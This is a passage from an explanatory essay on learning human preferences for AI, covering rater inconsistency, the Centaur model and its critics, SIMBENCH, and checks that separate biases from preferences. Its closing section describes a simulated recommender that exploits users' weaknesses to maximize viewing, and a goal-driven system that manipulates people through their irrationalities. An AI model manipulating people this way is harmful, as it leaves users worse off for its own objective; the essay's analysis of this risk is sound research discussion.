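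In another dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be. When two requests meant the same thing but used different words, 17% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. Careless clicking, a problem in the online gambling experiments, can't explain all the inconsistency, because people who passed attention checks were inconsistent too.

Less consistent people gave lower harm ratings, by 13 points on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent people, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. They treat this as evidence that unstable ratings bias the results. But someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly be removing lenient people instead of unreliable ones. We don't yet know whether this filtering leads to better reward models.

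People who each give the same answer every time may still disagree with one another because they understand the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another comforting, and a third practical. Repeating the question won't reveal this difference, so the researcher has to ask them what they meant. If they all want the same things from a chatbot, she should write a clearer question, but if they want different things, she should keep their answers separate.

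## Does predicting choices well show that preferences have been learned?

Researchers usually judge a reward model by how often it predicts which answer people will choose, and they judge models of chess players and gamblers similarly. The largest test of this approach uses Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues used it to train Centaur, a model that predicts what people will do in any experiment that can be described in words.

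### Ten million choices as text

Binz and colleagues rewrote each participant's session as a transcript. It starts with the instructions, for example to win as many points as possible from two slot machines, and then lists the key the person pressed on each trial and the result. They added new parameters, equal to 0.15% of the original number, to Llama 3.1 70B, a language model made by Meta. They trained only these parameters, to make the recorded key presses as probable as possible.

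Psych-101 includes both choices13k and CPC18, but in many of its other experiments the instructions set the goal. For example, someone asked to predict rain from a set of tarot cards is trying to predict correctly, so her answers show how she learns and what she overlooks, but little about what she wants. Choices between gambles, or between sooner and later payments, depend more on personal taste. Binz and colleagues also note that the collection is heavily skewed towards people in rich Western countries and neglects information about individuals, such as age and personality.

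Centaur was trained on data from 90% of the participants and tested on the rest. The score is the average of $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the choice the participant made. Developers use the same penalty to train reward models, and lower is better. Guessing at random between two options scores 0.69. Centaur was compared with Llama without the extra training, and with cognitive models, which are formulas that psychologists designed for particular tasks.

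| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A slot-machine task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions from a law school test | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically assigned a probability of $e^{-0.44}$, or 64%, to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for the cognitive models. It predicted choices better than the cognitive model in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues had one to compare. They also let Centaur play whole sessions by itself, which is harder because its predictions must then build on its own earlier choices instead of a person's real ones. In one slot-machine task it earned 54.1 points on average, close to the 52.8 that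 people earned.

The comparison with cognitive models was uneven, though. According to the supplement to *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, each cognitive model used one set of parameters for all participants. The prospect theory model therefore makes the same prediction for everyone who faces a given gamble, while Centaur can adjust to a person's earlier choices. Suppose half the participants always take the safe option and half always gamble. A model that makes the same prediction for everyone can't score better than 0.69. A program that gives a 90% chance that each person will repeat their last choice scores 0.11 from the second choice on, even though it contains no information about money or risk.

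### What the critics tested

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of choices. Centaur beat the cognitive models even without a description of the task, but did worse than them on some other tasks when it wasn't given the history of choices.

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition*, Liu and Ding (2025) altered the transcripts of the four tasks on which Centaur did best. In one version, they deleted the instructions but kept the record of each trial. In another, they replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J at every choice. In both versions, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models did on all four tasks. When Liu and Ding deleted everything except the keys people had pressed, Centaur still outperformed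 the cognitive models on two of the four. The original transcripts gave significantly better predictions than any altered version, so Centaur makes some use of the text other than the key presses.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions. The false order is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The rest of the transcript shows someone pressing other keys and earning points, so a good predictor of people should infer that this person is ignoring the order. To test Centaur fairly, researchers would have to give the same order to real participants and compare their choices with Centaur's predictions. The result with the keys alone is harder to explain away. That text contains no payoffs, so the predictions can't depend on how anyone values payoffs.

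A model that uses a person's past choices to predict her next one isn't always taking a shortcut. Someone who has turned down ten gambles probably dislikes risk, and a good model of her preferences should take that into account. But she may also just have got used to pressing the same key, and both explanations predict that she will press it again.

Other critics object to treating prediction as an explanation of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and argues that it would probably fit any data with regular patterns, whether or not people produced them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly argues that human-like output is not evidence of a human-like mechanism. In their own tests, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's (University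 of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*). *Centaur: A model without a theory* disputes the theoretical claims made for Centaur but describes Psych-101 as a valuable resource.

Binz conceded to The New York Times (2025) that Centaur doesn't yet provide a new theory of the mind, but said he hopes it can serve as a benchmark for theories. He and his colleagues don't seem to have published a formal reply to the later tests, and Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking* reports that they hadn't answered its questions by publication.

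Their original paper shows how such a benchmark could work. People had chosen between two products using ratings from four experts, and a language model generated the hypothesis that they counted positive ratings and used the best expert to break ties. Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and this rule got wrong, and found that people had sided with a better expert against the majority. A formula that combined the number of positive ratings with the quality of the experts then fitted the choices as well as Centaur did, and a researcher can read from it how much weight people gave to each.

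*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) acknowledges that Centaur sometimes departs from human behaviour, but reports that theories developed on its simulated choices predicted new people's behaviour better than the standard theories the search began with. It recommends switching to human participants once the rival theories make similar predictions or the experiments no longer resemble Centaur's training data. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) is more optimistic and describes such simulated data as often hard to distinguish from human behaviour, though it still recommends regular checks against real people.

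### How well do general language models do?

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, asked 45 language models to predict how groups of people had answered questions from 20 datasets, including choices13k and the Moral Machine. In its basic form, their score is

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{TVD}(P,Q)}{\text{TVD}(P,U)}\right).$$

Here $P$ is the way people's answers divide, $Q$ is the model's prediction, and $U$ gives every option an equal share. TVD, the total variation distance, is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose people split 80 to 20. Equal shares are wrong by 30 points and a prediction of 62 to 38 is wrong by 18, so the prediction scores 40. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 40.8, and ten models did worse than equal shares. (For the actual scores, Hu and colleagues divided by the average distance across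 each dataset, because a nearly even split would otherwise make even a small error look enormous.)

Larger models did better, so more recent ones may well score higher, but extra reasoning time didn't help. Training models to follow instructions improved their predictions where people largely agreed and made them worse where people were divided. That is a drawback for learning preferences, because information about preferences is most useful where people differ. The models also had more trouble with religious and ideological groups. Even a score of 100 would show only that a model can predict how a group divides, not what any member of it wants.

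### Equal predictions, opposite advice

Suppose that in one model of Alice, she values donuts at 10 and the cafe at 6, and plans well. In another, she values the cafe at 10 and donuts at 6, but has the hyperbolic discounting described earlier. Both models predict that she will take the short road and stop at the donut shop, so we can't tell from her usual lunches which is right, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect. But a machine choosing her route should send her past the donut shop if the first model is right, and down another street if the second is.

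The two models would make different predictions if she ordered lunch in advance. If both meals arrive at noon, the delay is the same for each and cancels out, so the model with hyperbolic discounting predicts that she will order from the cafe, while the other still predicts donuts. A researcher can look for differences like this with four checks, starting with the one where the right answer is known.

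### Hide a known payoff

Suppose players in an online game choose between baskets of fruit. An apple earns 2 points and a pear earns 1. The players know this, but the researcher gives her method only their choices. Offered one apple or one pear, they take the apple 73% of the time. Offered one apple or three pears, they take the apple 27% of the time. If $a$ and $p$ are the values of an apple and a pear, the softmax rule gives

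$$\beta(a - p) = \ln\frac{0.73}{0.27} \approx 1, \qquad \beta(a - 3p) = \ln\frac{0.27}{0.73} \approx -1.$$

Subtracting gives $2\beta p = 2$, so $\beta p = 1$ and $\beta a = 2$. The method has recovered the hidden ratio of 2 to 1.

Suppose the pears look small on the screen, and players choose as if each earned only half a point. They take the apple 82% of the time against one pear and 62% against three. The same calculation gives $\beta p = 0.5$ and $\beta a = 2$, a ratio of 4 to 1. These values reproduce both choice rates exactly, but they are wrong. A machine that relied on them would give a player one apple when three pears would earn her one more point.

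If the method fails this check, the assumed planner may be wrong, the players may have wanted something besides points, or the baskets may not have varied enough to reveal the values. The researcher can test the last explanation by simulating players who follow the assumed planner exactly. If the method also fails on them, she needs different baskets. If it succeeds, collecting more choices of the same kind from real players won't fix the problem.

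Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) hid biases instead of payoffs in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*. Their simulated drivers crossed a grid with traffic cones, parked cars and patches of ice. Each planned its route using only the objects it noticed. A driver with a strong bias to ignore ice would go straight over it, and a method that assumed the driver had noticed the ice could infer that the driver didn't mind the risk of sliding into a parked car.

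The method estimated the bias about cones accurately from 125 trips by each of 1,000 simulated drivers, but it estimated the bias about parked cars less accurately. Drivers lost 10 points for hitting a cone and 100 for hitting a parked car. Because the penalty for hitting a parked car was so large, drivers tended to pay attention to parked cars even if they had a bias to ignore them, so the bias seldom affected their routes. Banerjee and colleagues then applied the method to simulated drivers in real traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a driverless car company. Because the drivers in both tests were simulated, the results show that the method can recover biases from behaviour its own model generated, but not that human attention follows that model.

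### Follow the same people into a changed setting

The researcher can next change something that shouldn't affect what people want. In the fruit game, she could draw the pears larger. If players now count them properly, they will take the apple over three pears 27% of the time, while the model with the 4 to 1 ratio will still predict 62%. This wrong prediction would show that the model treated an effect of the picture as a preference. To check that players hadn't learned the game or changed their minds in between, she can bring back the small pears and see whether the old choices return.

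Centaur was also tested in a changed setting, with magic carpets, but on different people, so the test showed only that Centaur had learned something people have in common. Kim and colleagues tested the same people on road layouts and traffic left out of the training data. They set aside 8 of the 40 maps shared by their 52 road crossers and 4 of the 22 traffic scenarios shared by their 47 drivers. The gains in accuracy described earlier, about 10 percentage points in the first game and 9 in the second, were on these unseen maps and scenarios. This is a mild version of the check, since the game and its scoring stayed the same.

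Kim and colleagues also found that their measures of planning depth correlated with self-reported anxiety and motor impulsivity (acting without thinking). This suggests that the measures capture something about people beyond how they play the game. But the samples are small, with less than a thousandth as many people as Psych-101. A correlation of 0.3 among 52 people, for example, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.53. A link with anxiety would also be hard to interpret, because an anxious person waiting at the kerb may be looking further ahead or may just dislike being hit by a car more than other people do.

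### Transfer to another dataset

A model that predicts choices well within one experiment may still fail on data from another, as the gambling models fitted to laboratory data did on choices13k. A researcher can separate some of the possible causes by re-estimating one part of the model at a time. If adjusting the consistency parameter $\beta$ restores the predictions, the new participants probably differ only in how careful they are. If the predictions recover only when the rewards change, people may want different things in the two settings. If neither works, the planner was probably specific to the original task.

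All 160 experiments in Psych-101 have the same format, so a researcher can easily leave out a whole experiment, train a model on the others, and test how well it predicts the choices in the one left out. Accurate predictions could still come from a tendency to repeat the last key press, which could carry over between experiments without any shared preference, so she should also test the model with the earlier choices removed from its input.

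### Ask what people endorse on reflection

None of these checks can show whether Alice's visits to the donut shop are a mistake. The researcher could show Alice what the model inferred and what a machine would do in response, such as steering her down another street, and ask what she thinks. The researcher could then correct any factual errors, let Alice try the new route for a week, and ask again. It would help to ask both before and after lunch, because the smell of donuts may affect the first answer and regret may affect the second.

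If Alice rejects the inferred preference each time, the model has probably mistaken a bias for something she wants. But she may instead be describing the person she would like to be, as people do when they save documentaries they never watch. If her answers keep changing, she may have no settled preference for the model to match, and the machine should leave the choice to her. This check also depends on the normative assumption that considered judgments count for more than impulses. Gorman and Armstrong suggest that people's *meta-preferences*, their views on how to settle conflicts among their own preferences, could supply such assumptions. For example, Alice might say that her health should come before her taste for sugar.

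### Could a system exploit what it has learned?

A model can fail all these checks and still predict people well enough to influence them. Gorman and Armstrong argue that a system with goals of its own is most dangerous if it has learned people's irrationalities but not their preferences. Such a system can get people's cooperation only by exploiting their weaknesses, whereas one that has learned what they want can offer them a decent trade.

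They illustrate this with a simulated recommender that picks one of 1,000 videos each day and tries to get a user to watch it to the end. The probability that she does is

$$P = e^{-\Delta_R^2 - \Delta_p^2},$$

where $\Delta_R$ measures how far the video is from her preferences and $\Delta_p$ how far its tricks, such as cliffhangers, are from the ones that work on her. Only her preferences affect what she gains from watching, which is $10 - 100\Delta_R^2$. Doing something else is worth 0.

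Suppose one video matches her tastes perfectly but uses the wrong tricks, with $\Delta_R^2 = 0$ and $\Delta_p^2 = 0.8$. She finishes it with probability 45% and gains 10. Another video has $\Delta_R^2 = 0.15$ and $\Delta_p^2 = 0.1$. She finishes it with probability 78% and loses 5, and the recommender picks this second video.

On average, 150 simulated users finished 77% of the videos chosen by a recommender that had full information about their preferences and weaknesses, and ended with a reward of about −2.4. When a recommender always picked the video they would most prefer, they finished only 46% but ended with a reward of about +3. Among the recommenders designed to maximize viewing, the one that started with information about preferences alone did the least harm, though its choices got worse for users as it learned their weaknesses. The one that started with information about weaknesses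 alone did the most harm at first and improved as it learned what users liked.

The simulation's results reflect its assumptions more than they test them. Gorman and Armstrong assumed that tricks increase viewing without benefiting users, and whether watching leaves users better or worse off depends on what else they could do with their time. If a perfectly matched video had been valued at 20 instead of 10, even the recommender with full knowledge would have left users better off than not watching, though still worse off than the recommender that served their preferences.

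Their advice to have AI learn values directly, without first learning biases, is also hard to follow. A machine that hasn't learned about hyperbolic discounting can't infer from Alice's lunches that she prefers the cafe. Asking her doesn't avoid the problem, because her answers are biased too. The harm in the simulation comes from the recommender's objective. A machine designed to help Alice eat well could use the same knowledge of her weakness to keep her away from the donut shop.

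The argument is more convincing for systems still in development. Gorman and Armstrong expect researchers to find the right normative assumptions by trial and error. Until then, the system will have learned a good deal about how people behave but won't reliably do what they want. A company could exploit its customers' weaknesses without even separating those weaknesses from preferences, by training a model like Centaur on customer records and searching for the offers customers are least likely to refuse.
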